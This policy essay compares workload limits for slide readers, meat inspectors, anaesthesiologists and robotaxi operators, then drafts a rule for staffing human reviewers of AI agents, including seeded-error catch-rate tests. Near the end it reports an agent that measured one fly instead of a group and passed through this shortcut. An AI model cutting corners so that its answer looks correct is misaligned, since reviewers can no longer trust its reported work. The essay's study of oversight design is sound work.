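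The slide limit depends on time spent screening, so someone who spends six and a half hours of an eight-hour shift at the microscope may read 81 slides, not 100. New York excludes breaks and other duties from the calculation. Roberson (2012), commenting for the American Society for Cytotechnology, asked for more accurate records of screening time because data entry and rest breaks take up part of the workday. Checking whether a laboratory keeps to the limit requires records of both slides and hours, and inspectors cited two laboratories in 2021 and 2024 for failing to ensure that these records were kept.

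### Slides that a machine examines first

US regulators approved the ThinPrep Imaging System in 2003 and a rival, FocalPoint GS, in 2008, according to *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*. ThinPrep picks out the 22 fields of view most likely to contain abnormal cells, and FocalPoint picks out ten. A person who sees nothing wrong in those fields can report the slide as normal, but has to search the whole slide if anything looks suspicious.

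The daily maximum was 200 slides with ThinPrep and 170 with FocalPoint. In the clinical study behind the ThinPrep figure, people had to search 22% of slides in full. Faison (2012) calculated that if 200 such slides fill eight hours, and a full search takes 4.8 minutes, checking the selected fields takes about 1.35 minutes. For any share m of slides that need a full search,

minutes for 200 slides = 200 × (1.35 + 4.8 × m).

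Faison warned that this way of counting fails when a laboratory must search more slides in full than the study did. If half of the 200 slides need a full search, those 100 use up the day's allowance, and the reader still has another 100 to check.

Laboratories can avoid this by counting the two kinds of work separately. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* explains that checking only the selected fields counts as half a slide, and a full search adds one full slide. Under a limit of 100 slides a day, a person may examine 100 / (0.5 + m) slides, where m is the fraction that also get a full search.

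| Slides that need a full search | Time for 200 slides | Slides allowed under the half-slide count | Time for those slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.1 hours | 166 | 5.1 hours |
| 22% | 8.0 hours | 138 | 5.5 hours |
| 50% | 12.5 hours | 100 | 6.3 hours |

The half-slide count allows fewer slides when more of them need a full search, so the work always fits in the day. The spare time in the last column is less certain, because Faison calculated the 1.35 minutes from the old limit and didn't time anyone.

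Even this count may allow too much work. In a small study published in 2010, Tarik Elsheikh and colleagues found that people using ThinPrep became significantly less accurate when they read more than 100 slides a day. A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides a day under the half-slide count. If 22% of slides need a full search, a count of 70 equals about 97 actual slides, roughly half the original ThinPrep limit.

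A company that uses AI to help its reviewers could easily repeat the original mistake. Suppose an AI system highlights the suspicious lines in each change at the invented company, and reviewers read only those lines unless something looks wrong. Reading them takes 3 minutes, and a full review adds 6 more. The manager therefore doubles each reviewer's load from 60 changes a day to 120. If 30% of changes need a full review, the work takes 9.6 hours, but each reviewer has only 6. The easiest way to finish on time is to find nothing suspicious, because every suspicion adds 6 minutes. Counting the full reviews separately would set the load at 75 changes, which would take exactly 6 hours.

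Hologic's newer Genius system shows people a gallery of cells that AI has selected from the slide. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* describes laboratories with too few staff and short deadlines, so they have good reason to want each person to review more slides. For machines that show only part of a slide, the manufacturer's instructions can allow a person to review more than 100 slides a day. Regulators review those instructions, but a higher limit makes the machine easier to sell.

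A limit on each person's workload also does not ensure that every slide gets read. *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists via excluding cytology-negative slides* tested an AI system that called nearly 70% of slides normal. Cytologists agreed about 98.27% of those 29,625 slides and found mild or uncertain abnormalities in the remaining 510 or so. That is encouraging, although the cytologists may have missed some of the same abnormalities as the AI. If a laboratory left all those slides unread, its staff would stay well within any daily limit, but nobody would catch the AI's mistakes before they affected patients. In the same way, a company could meet a strict limit on reviews per person by reviewing less of its agents' work.

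### Line speeds in slaughterhouses

US law requires a government inspector to examine every carcass. Under older systems for chickens, each inspector examined up to about 35 birds a minute, or one every 1.7 seconds. In 2014 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) introduced a voluntary system in which the plant's own workers first remove carcasses with visible defects. One inspector then looks at all the remaining birds as they pass, and another takes samples and checks the plant's procedures.

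The limit under this system is 140 birds a minute, or 0.43 seconds per bird. USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) also granted waivers to 20 plants from an earlier pilot project, letting them run at up to 175 a minute, or 0.34 seconds per bird. Nobody can examine a whole chicken carefully in that time, so the system depends heavily on the plant's sorting and on the samples.

USDA has an inspector at the end of each line partly because of a lawsuit. It first planned to have its inspectors watch plant workers sort the carcasses. The inspectors' union sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that watching someone else inspect a carcass wasn't the inspection the law required. USDA then put an inspector back on each line. That inspector now sees every bird, but the ruling didn't settle how much time they must have to look at each one.

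For pigs, the limit of 1,106 an hour comes from a system with up to seven inspectors on the line. A voluntary system introduced in 2019 cut the inspectors to three, with plant workers again sorting the animals first, and removed the speed limit. In 2021 a federal court in Minnesota restored the limit because USDA hadn't properly considered the safety of plant workers. With three inspectors instead of seven, the same limit meant 369 pigs an hour per inspector, up from 158.

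USDA has since tried to raise or remove both limits. In March 2025 it extended waivers for faster plants and stopped requiring them to submit data on worker safety. In February 2026 it proposed to let chicken plants run at up to 175 birds a minute (Hogan Lovells, *USDA proposes to increase line speeds for young chicken, turkey, and swine*). Pork plants in the newer system would choose their own speeds as long as they could keep hazards under control, though an inspector could still slow the line (FSIS, *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System*, 2026). PolicyRisk's *Pork Plants Get Green Light to Speed Up Slaughter Lines?* (2026) adds that plants would no longer have to report each year on worker conditions. Both rules were still proposals in late May, according to Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency* (2026).

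USDA (2026) argues that the limits are outdated and that faster lines will lower food prices. The industry agrees. In the Meat Institute's *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry*, the trade group's president, Julie Anna Potts, says permanent rules would let companies invest with more certainty. The group also points out that inspectors can slow or stop any line, but that power isn't much help if they can't see what is wrong. Some inspectors from the pork pilot said in sworn statements in 2015 that the lines ran too fast for proper inspection and that plant workers missed contamination.

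The evidence on food safety is poor. USDA's inspector general reported in 2013 that three of the ten pork plants with the most recorded violations were among the five plants in the pilot. But inspectors in the pilot did more checks away from the line, so they may have recorded violations that inspectors elsewhere missed. That year, the Government Accountability Office also criticised USDA for drawing conclusions from limited data on the pork plants. The results from the faster chicken plants are hard to generalise too, because those plants volunteered and may have been better run than most.

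Researchers have better data on injuries. In studies for USDA published in January 2025, a team led by the University of California, San Francisco found that 81% of the poultry workers and 46% of the pork workers they assessed were at high risk of injuries such as carpal tunnel syndrome. In the poultry plants, the risk was associated with the number of birds each worker handled per minute, but wasn't clearly associated with line speed. A plant that speeds up its line can keep the number of birds per worker constant by hiring enough extra workers, and a plant that leaves jobs unfilled can raise it without changing the line speed.

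### Medicare's limit of four operations

Since the early 1980s, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has made its usual payment for "medical direction" of anaesthesia only if the anaesthesiologist directs no more than four operations at once. The anaesthesiologist must also examine each patient beforehand, take part in the most demanding stages, check on the patient often, and stay close enough to deal with an emergency. When Medicare introduced these terms, officials suspected that some anaesthesiologists were charging for operations in which they had done little.

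These are conditions for payment, and Medicare didn't derive the number four from a study of how many rooms someone can safely cover. Many hospitals still treat four rooms as the normal maximum when planning staffing, but most patients have an anaesthesiologist who is covering fewer. In the study of major operations by Burns and colleagues, which linked heavier loads to worse outcomes, the anaesthesiologist averaged more than three overlapping operations in only 12% of cases.

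An anaesthesiologist can stay within the limit and still be unable to do everything the limit is supposed to guarantee. In a 2012 study, Richard Epstein and Franklin Dexter used a hospital's records to work out how often two patients would need the anaesthesiologist for a critical stage at the same time. This would happen at least once on 35% of days with two rooms per anaesthesiologist, and on 99% of days with three. Most of the conflicts came early in the morning, when several operations started together. Staggering the start times could prevent many of them without extra staff. A company could likewise stagger its agents' start times so that they don't all need approval at once.

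Hospitals can sometimes avoid the limit. If an anaesthesiologist directs more than four operations at once, Medicare pays them much less for each. But where state law and the hospital allow nurse anaesthetists to work without medical direction, the hospital can bill for the nurse alone. Medicare then pays the nurse the full amount it would otherwise split between the nurse and the doctor, and nobody has to document that the doctor met the conditions for medical direction. An anaesthesiologist may still be helping in those rooms, so billing records don't always show how many operations one person is covering.

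### China's limit of three robotaxis

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully autonomous taxis (a ratio of "no less than 1:3"). The city government must approve remote supervision, and the taxis must stay in designated areas. Local transport authorities may set stricter requirements. The guidelines don't explain why the ministry chose three.

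Taken literally, the ratio covers hardly any existing robotaxi, because it applies only to "fully autonomous" vehicles, which under the Chinese classification can drive themselves in any conditions a human driver could handle. "Highly autonomous" vehicles, also called Level 4, can do so only in certain conditions, and the guideline requires them to have a safety officer on board. Pony.ai, one of China's largest robotaxi companies, describes its technology as Level 4, but its driverless taxis carry no safety officer. They operate with permission from cities, which have been writing their own rules. Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) reports that new regulations in Wuhan and Beijing were due to take effect in March and April 2025.

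The ministry doesn't appear to have formally loosened the ratio. Drafting notes by the China Academy of Transportation Sciences (2025), the ministry's research institute, still cite 1:3. When Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the guideline in October 2025, it found no final version replacing the trial one.

Operators have moved far beyond it anyway. WeRide went from ten vehicles per person in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *WeRide*, a page by the consultancy ChoZan, and Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that it was aiming for 30 by the end of the year. These ratios are about the same as Waymo's across its worldwide fleet. Goldman Sachs estimates a much lower six vehicles per remote worker, rising to 26 by 2035, according to Wong's *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. Goldman may be counting all remote workers, while the companies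 count only those on duty. Filling one post around the clock takes about four and a half full-time employees, so six vehicles per employee could mean 27 per person on duty.

The job has also changed. The drafting notes describe someone who watches the vehicles and their surroundings during normal driving and can take over the controls. Pony.ai's operators instead respond when a vehicle or passenger needs help, and they never drive the vehicle. Three may be a sensible number of vehicles for one person to watch continuously, but it is a poor guide to how many that person could help on request.

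Companies save money by raising the ratio. In Pony AI Inc.'s *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), technology chief Tiancheng Lou lists more efficient remote assistance among the improvements that let the company grow profitably. Some of that efficiency comes from better driving. Pony.ai's operators told Wong that the vehicles now drive around obstacles that used to make them stop and request help.

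Staffing ratios based on ordinary days leave few spare operators for when many vehicles stop at once. In September 2025, hail in Beijing made some of Pony.ai's taxis pull over at the same time. An operator spent several hours checking that they had stopped safely and calling the passengers inside. On March 31, 2026, nearly 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stalled in Wuhan after a system failure, according to Caixin's *China robotaxi firms expand fleets despite regulatory pause* (2026). Suppose 100 vehicles in a fleet of 400 stop at once and each needs 5 minutes of an operator's time. With one operator for every three vehicles, the 133 operators on duty can help everyone in 5 minutes. With one for every 40, only ten are on duty, and the last passenger waits 45 minutes for help to begin.

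Three ministries met in mid-April to discuss the failure and demand improvements, EVMagz (2026) reports. Fleets kept growing during the regulatory pause that followed. By late May, Pony.ai had added 250 vehicles, bringing its fleet to 1,700. In August the government released a mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems. It takes effect in July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

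### How limits lose their effect

All of these limits apply to something easy to count, but the work involved can change while the count stays the same.

| Limit | What it counts | What can change without breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 smears a day | Slides, with extra weight for a full search | How hard each slide is to read |
| 140 chickens a minute | Birds passing on the line | How many birds each plant worker handles |
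| Four operations at once | Overlapping operations | How many patients need the doctor at the same moment |
| Three robotaxis per operator | Vehicles | How often each vehicle needs help |

The half-slide count shows that regulators can update an outdated unit of workload. The count works because a full search is easy to define and record. Agents' work is more varied, so a company would need several categories of review and would have to retime each one whenever it changed its agents or tools.

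Exemptions can also become the new rule. USDA now relies on the experience of the 20 chicken plants with waivers to raise the limit for every plant in the newer system. Waivers are a reasonable way to learn whether a limit is too strict, if somebody measures what the inspectors miss at the higher speed and includes plants that didn't volunteer. In China, companies got the exemption through city permits, and they publish little about how well their operators cope.

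Checks on these limits mostly measure how much work people were given, and seldom how well they did it. Smear readers are the exception, because US rules require them to take a yearly test on slides with known diagnoses. The test allows up to two hours for ten slides, or 12 minutes each. A reader working at the legal maximum has 4.8 minutes per slide, so they could pass the test comfortably and still miss abnormal cells at that speed.

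## Writing a minimum staffing rule for AI oversight

Laws set numerical limits for smear readers and slaughter lines. The European Union's AI Act, the main law on human oversight of AI, requires oversight but lets organisations decide how many people it takes. A regulator setting a minimum, or a company committing itself to one, would have to choose what to count and how to check it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

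The Act's oversight duties cover "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, override its output and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

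The article sets a minimum number of people only for systems that identify someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities can be exempt from this requirement if the law treats it as disproportionate.

The organisation that uses the system has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A regulator could argue that reviewers with 54 seconds per change lack the necessary support, but the argument might fail because the article leaves the organisation free to organise its own resources.

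A supplier could still set a number in its instructions, which can include oversight measures and which users of a high-risk system must follow. Manufacturers of some smear-reading machines already set workload limits this way, and an AI supplier would have the same commercial reason to set the limit high.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own safety laws. Lawmakers blamed delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

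The duties may not cover the invented company, because its agents edit software and records. But the law firm Hogan Lovells reads the Commission's draft guidelines as treating general-purpose AI, including agents, as high-risk unless its documentation consistently rules out high-risk uses. Adding a human reviewer wouldn't by itself change that classification.

### Official guidance and new proposals

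The European Commission must publish guidelines on how to apply both articles. In May 2026, its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* described guidance on these duties as still to come.

Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, acknowledges in its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) that people often can't check every action because there are too many. For high-risk systems, the guideline still usually recommends checking every action, "even if the volume of actions is high", but it sets no workload limit. The invented company could follow this advice with 67 reviewers who each have 6 minutes per change, or with ten who each have 54 seconds.

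Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, has published guidance specifically on AI agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes continuous oversight of every agent as impractical at scale. It recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and refusal by default when supervisors can't be reached. It also recommends that organisations audit their reviewers by tracking how often they overrule agents and how quickly they respond, though neither measure shows whether reviewers still catch errors.

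American proposals mostly try to define a proper review. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* found bills that variously require "oversight", "meaningful review", "involvement" or "intervention". The California Legislature's *SB 947*, a 2026 bill, would require an independent investigation by a person when an employer relied mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. A draft initiative on the Colorado General Assembly's website excludes reviewers who lack authority or information, or who rubber-stamp the result.

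These definitions would rule out the worst practices, but they don't limit how many cases one person handles. The robotaxi bill planned by Senator Markey's office (2026) would set standards for remote assistants' location, qualifications and connection delays, but the announcement includes no limit on vehicles per assistant. China's guideline is rare in giving a number, three robotaxis per safety officer.

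### Four kinds of rule

A regulator could limit the number of agents per reviewer, limit reviews per hour, require a method for calculating staffing, or require a minimum catch rate.

| What the rule sets | What it secures | Easiest way around it | What an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per reviewer | More reviewers as the company adds agents | Merge agents, or count managers as reviewers | Staff rota and list of agents |
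| Reviews per hour | Time for each review | Make each item bigger, or review fewer | Time stamps from the review software |
| A staffing method | Staffing that fits the work | Use optimistic figures | The company's data and independent timings |
| A tested catch rate | Reviewers who find errors | Plant easy errors | Several hundred seeded errors |

A limit of 20 agents per reviewer would require the invented company to have ten reviewers. If it merged its agents in pairs, it would need only five, each responsible for 800 changes a day instead of 400. An inspector could check the ratio in an afternoon but wouldn't learn much from it. A ratio like this makes more sense for vehicles, because they can't be merged.

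A limit of ten reviews an hour gives reviewers an average of 6 minutes for each. But a company would comply even if its only reviewer read 60 changes a day and left 3,940 unread. A company could also make one review cover many actions. In Tencent's coding assistant, one of IMDA's case studies, a user's approval of a command can remain valid permanently for a project, although the software can request approval again if a later command looks suspicious. This spares users repetitive requests, but one approval may cover thousands of actions. A rule that limits reviews therefore also has to set a minimum amount of work to be reviewed, and count larger items for more.

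A required method can account for all of this, but the result depends on the figures a company puts in. If the invented company claimed that a careful review took 3 minutes instead of 6, the number of reviewers it needed would fall from 67 to 34. To check the claim, an inspector would have to time some reviews. If review times typically vary by about half their average, estimating the average to within 10% takes

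(1.96 × 0.5 / 0.1)² ≈ 96 reviews,

or nearly ten hours of observation. The inspector would also have to judge whether those reviews were careful. California's hospitals wrote their own staffing plans in the 1990s, and the plans did little to constrain them.

A required catch rate is the only one of the four that tests whether reviewers find errors. Suppose the company must show that its reviewers catch at least 75% of 300 seeded errors. A team whose true catch rate is 80% would pass almost 99% of the time, and a team at 70% would pass about 3% of the time. With only 100 seeded errors, the better team would fail about one test in 11 and the worse team would pass one in six.

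If each seeded error takes 30 minutes to write and 6 minutes to review, 300 of them take 180 hours, or about $12,000 at the reviewers' pay rate. A company could cheat by planting obvious errors or warning its reviewers. Reviewers could also pass by rejecting everything, so the rule has to limit false alarms.

AESIA recommends a similar test, in which a system produces "forced errors" to see whether people notice. It would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could become a real one. This caution makes sense for an insulin pump, one of its examples, because a doctor might approve a false dose and a patient might inject it. But where software can stop a planted error from taking effect, testing during normal work is more informative, because people check harder when they suspect a test.

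### A draft rule

Workload limits are easy to check every day, while catch-rate tests take longer but show whether the workload is reasonable. A rule for the invented company could combine them.

1. A person must approve every payment, deletion and change to a user account before it takes effect. If nobody answers, the agent must not go ahead.
2. Reviewers must examine every other change that the filter flags, plus 45 unflagged changes a day that software selects at random.
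3. No reviewer may examine more than 60 changes a day, except in a trial of a higher limit that the regulator has approved. A change that takes 12 minutes to check carefully counts as two.
4. Each quarter, an independent tester must put 430 seeded errors through the filter. The filter must flag at least 60% of them. Reviewers must catch at least 75% of those they receive, and reject no more than 10% of sound changes.
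5. The company must be able to bring in six more trained reviewers within half an hour, and must prove it in two unannounced drills a year.
6. When reviewers are short, the company must pause agents until the work fits the daily limit. If it fails a quarterly test, it must halve the number of agents running until it passes another.
7. The company, not the reviewer, is responsible for errors that a reviewer misses while working within these limits.
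8. The company must time its reviews and repeat the test whenever it changes its agents' model. It must also reconsider every number in this rule once a year.

On an ordinary day, reviewers would have 100 irreversible changes to approve, 568 other flagged changes, 45 unflagged ones and about five seeded errors. That makes 718 reviews, which takes 12 people. The company has ten, so it must either hire two more, at $200,000 a year, or run fewer agents. Each agent produces an average of 3.34 changes a day that someone must review (668 / 200), and the random sample and seeded errors add 50. With r reviewers on duty,

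agents allowed = (60 × r − 50) / 3.34.

Ten reviewers could cover 164 agents, so the company would have to pause 36. Software could apply this formula every morning, so that a manager wouldn't have to make an unpopular decision. Agents in the middle of a task, such as moving customer records, would need to reach a safe stopping point before being paused.

The 12 reviewers can handle 120 changes an hour, which is also how many arrive. If arrivals double for an hour, the backlog reaches 120 and stays there, because nobody has spare time to clear it. If six more people start after half an hour, the backlog is 90 at the end of the surge, and the 18 reviewers clear it in another hour and a half.

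The rule lets many errors through. If the filter flags 70% of the day's 40 serious errors and reviewers catch 80% of those they see, about 23 are caught and 17 get through. A company that barely passed both parts of the test would catch about 18. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the errors do. To catch 80% of all errors with these reviewers, the company would have to review everything.

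### Checking compliance

Inspectors could start by choosing a few days without notice and comparing the number of changes each person handled, according to the review software's records, with payroll and staff rotas. The logs that the AI Act requires would help show what agents did, but Article 26 doesn't require them to include how long a person spent on each item. A staffing rule would have to require records of that time separately.

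Reviewers are also an easy source of information about violations. Anyone asked to examine an 80th change in a day outside an approved trial knows that the company is breaking the rule. Reviewers need a way to report this without risking their jobs.

The seeded errors are harder to police because the company benefits if they are easy to catch. A regulator could keep a secret collection of errors drawn from incidents at many companies and adapt them to each workplace. This would also expose reviewers to kinds of error their own employer had never thought of.

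A company that sets its own staffing rule has no outside inspector unless it hires one. At a minimum, the person who writes the seeded errors shouldn't report to whoever is responsible for the agents' output. The company could also publish its test results, so that customers would notice if it stopped. Its suppliers may hold some of the evidence, and Data & Society, a US research institute, recommends that organisations secure access to incident logs and the right to an independent assessment before they adopt an agent.

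### Whether oversight rules only shift blame

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), the Data & Society report behind that recommendation, argues that requiring a person to oversee AI can make things worse. It argues that people can usefully intervene only if they understand an agent, see what it is doing and are able to control it. Companies often provide only a pause button or an approval prompt, because these are easier to build than a clear account of the agent's work. When something goes wrong, the person who clicked "approve" takes the blame for a failure that others caused. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

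In his 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. He argued that the policies therefore give false reassurance, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and suppliers to avoid responsibility.

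A tested catch rate measures whether people find errors, not just whether someone is present. If Cigna's doctors signed rejections without opening the files, as ProPublica reported, they would have missed every mistake planted in those files to test them. A catch-rate requirement would have exposed the problem within weeks, while state laws requiring a doctor's review didn't.

The reply is weaker when the errors are in how an agent worked. Passi and Singh studied a biology laboratory that tested agents on routine research tasks. One agent, asked to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and off, measured only one fly. By chance, its answer was close enough to count as correct, and the team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Reviewers who catch seeded wrong answers could still miss a shortcut like this, so some of the seeds should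 be correct answers that an agent reached by an unacceptable method.

Measuring reviewers' accuracy also doesn't settle who is to blame for missed errors. An employer could punish reviewers for each error they miss, even if they catch 80%. At European airports, screeners who score low must take more training. This is reasonable if one screener does badly, but if the whole team is overloaded, it treats a staffing problem as a personal failing. The draft rule therefore makes the company responsible for missed errors and requires it to pause agents after a failed test. Both provisions could still fail if managers found other reasons to dismiss reviewers who slowed the agents down.

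Green's point about false reassurance is the hardest to answer. A company that passed every test could advertise its results while 17 serious errors a day got through. The tests also can't show whether the company should be using agents for that work at all. Green proposes that before government agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using it, provide evidence that their planned oversight works, and get public approval. A catch-rate test could provide the evidence about oversight, but the decision to use the system needs a separate justification.

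None of this is an argument against staffing rules as such. Passi and Singh say that any oversight requirement should come with dedicated time, training and staff. Their evidence comes from fieldwork in one laboratory, so it shows how oversight can fail but not how often it does. Passi also co-wrote the Mitchell et al. and Dhanorkar et al. papers, so the agreement among the three papers is less independent than it looks.

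### Keeping the numbers up to date

Any fixed number may soon be wrong. IMDA revised its framework within months of launching it, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The company may need fewer than 12 reviewers if agents start making fewer errors, or 60 changes a day may be too many if their errors become harder to spot.

A review date is the usual answer, but it works only if missing the review has a consequence. China's trial ratio for robotaxis remained the written rule while companies went far beyond it. Companies benefit from delay if a limit expires automatically, but if it stays in force until someone produces new evidence, a company that wants a higher limit has a reason to collect that evidence.

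The invented company might ask to raise its limit from 60 changes a day to 80. With the regulator's approval, it could run a trial in which some reviewers handled 80 and others 60, with the same mix of seeded errors. Companies that volunteer for such trials may be unusually well run, so the regulator should also require some that didn't volunteer to take part. The regulator should be able to lower the limit when the results are bad.

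The required catch rate will probably need changing less often than the workload limit, because it doesn't depend on how long a review takes. It isn't permanent, though, because if agents came to make far fewer serious errors, a regulator could require less routine review while still requiring human approval for payments and deletions.
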